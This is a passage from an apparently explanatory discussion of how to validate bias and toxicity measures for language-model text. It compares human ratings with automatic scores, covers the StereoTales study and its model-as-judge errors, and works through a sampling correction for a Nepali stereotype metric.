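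Human ratings also reveal faults that a combined score hides. Yang and colleagues had three annotators rate the fluency of 200 texts from each of three systems on a scale of 1 to 5. The original GPT-2 scored 4.03, and a debiasing method called A-INLP scored 2.03. The paper's automatic quality score, where lower is better, differed much less, at 33.2 and 36.3. It combines perplexity, which rose from 11.4 to 18.4, with a language modeling score. The language modeling score was larger and barely changed, so it masked most of the decline that the annotators noticed.

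How well a tool agrees with people can depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al.) compares the classifier's scores with three co-authors' judgments of 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts. It reports 88% agreement and a correlation of 0.83 for the web documents, but 80% and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. Checking the classifier only on human-written text would therefore have overstated its accuracy on model output. The expert review in the Nepali study has this limitation because the annotators read the reference sentences, not the completions.

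The largest recent set of human ratings, from *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different question. In the study, 23 models wrote roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and three models, two of them also among the 23, extracted the character's other attributes from the story. The researchers found 1,580 pairs of attributes that occurred together at least twice as often as expected.

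The researchers then asked 247 people in the UK to rate, from 1 to 5, whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype, and to say whether the pattern is frequent in reality. Each association got about eight ratings and counts as harmful if the median rating is at least 4. The participants saw statements of the associations, not the stories, so their ratings can show which patterns people object to but not whether software labelled a particular text correctly. To check the labelling, the researchers read 30 stories in English and French and found that the extracted attributes contradicted their own reading in 4.8% of cases.

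It is useful to separate how closely a completion matches a stereotype from how much harm the stereotype does. Similarity to a reference would show only the closeness of the match, even if an encoder measured it perfectly. A count that treats "Dalits are not allowed to enter temples" and a mild cliché as one biased completion each doesn't measure harm either.

Summarizing human ratings also requires a choice between a threshold and an average. The StereoTales website lists "rural" with "retired" as a harmful association although its mean rating is only 2.9. Seven ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 would produce this result, with a median of 4. An association rated 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5 would have a higher mean, 3.9, but would count as benign because its median is 3. With so few ratings, one person's answer can change the label.

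Le Jeune and colleagues also gave the rating task to the 23 models to test whether they could replace human raters. The average ratings of models and people had a rank correlation of 0.62, and a model's harmful-or-benign label matched the human one in 77% of cases on average. A rater who called all 784 associations in the main analysis benign would have been right more often, about 85% of the time, because only 118 of them were harmful.

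The errors were also systematic. Compared with people, the models underrated the harm of associations involving income, education, age, religion and immigration, and overrated the harm of those involving gender. An evaluator who used a model as the judge could therefore compare the categories incorrectly even if the overall average looked accurate, and would need to check each category separately to find the error.

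About 90% of Le Jeune and colleagues' panel was white, and everyone on it lived in the UK. They chose a single country because raters from different cultures would disagree more, and they accept that the panel will miss some stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. This would be a serious problem for sentences about Dalits or Bahuns, so a check of the Nepali measures would need readers who know Nepali society, including members of the groups described.

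Such a check need not cover every completion. Suppose, with invented results, that readers examine 100 random completions that the rule labelled stereotypical and 100 that it didn't, and find a stereotype in 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. With a biased completion rate of 0.745, the corrected share is

0.745 × 0.80 + 0.255 × 0.10 ≈ 0.62.

An estimate from two hundred readings would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That would be precise enough to show that the reported level was too high, but not to confirm a change of 1.5 points between temperatures.
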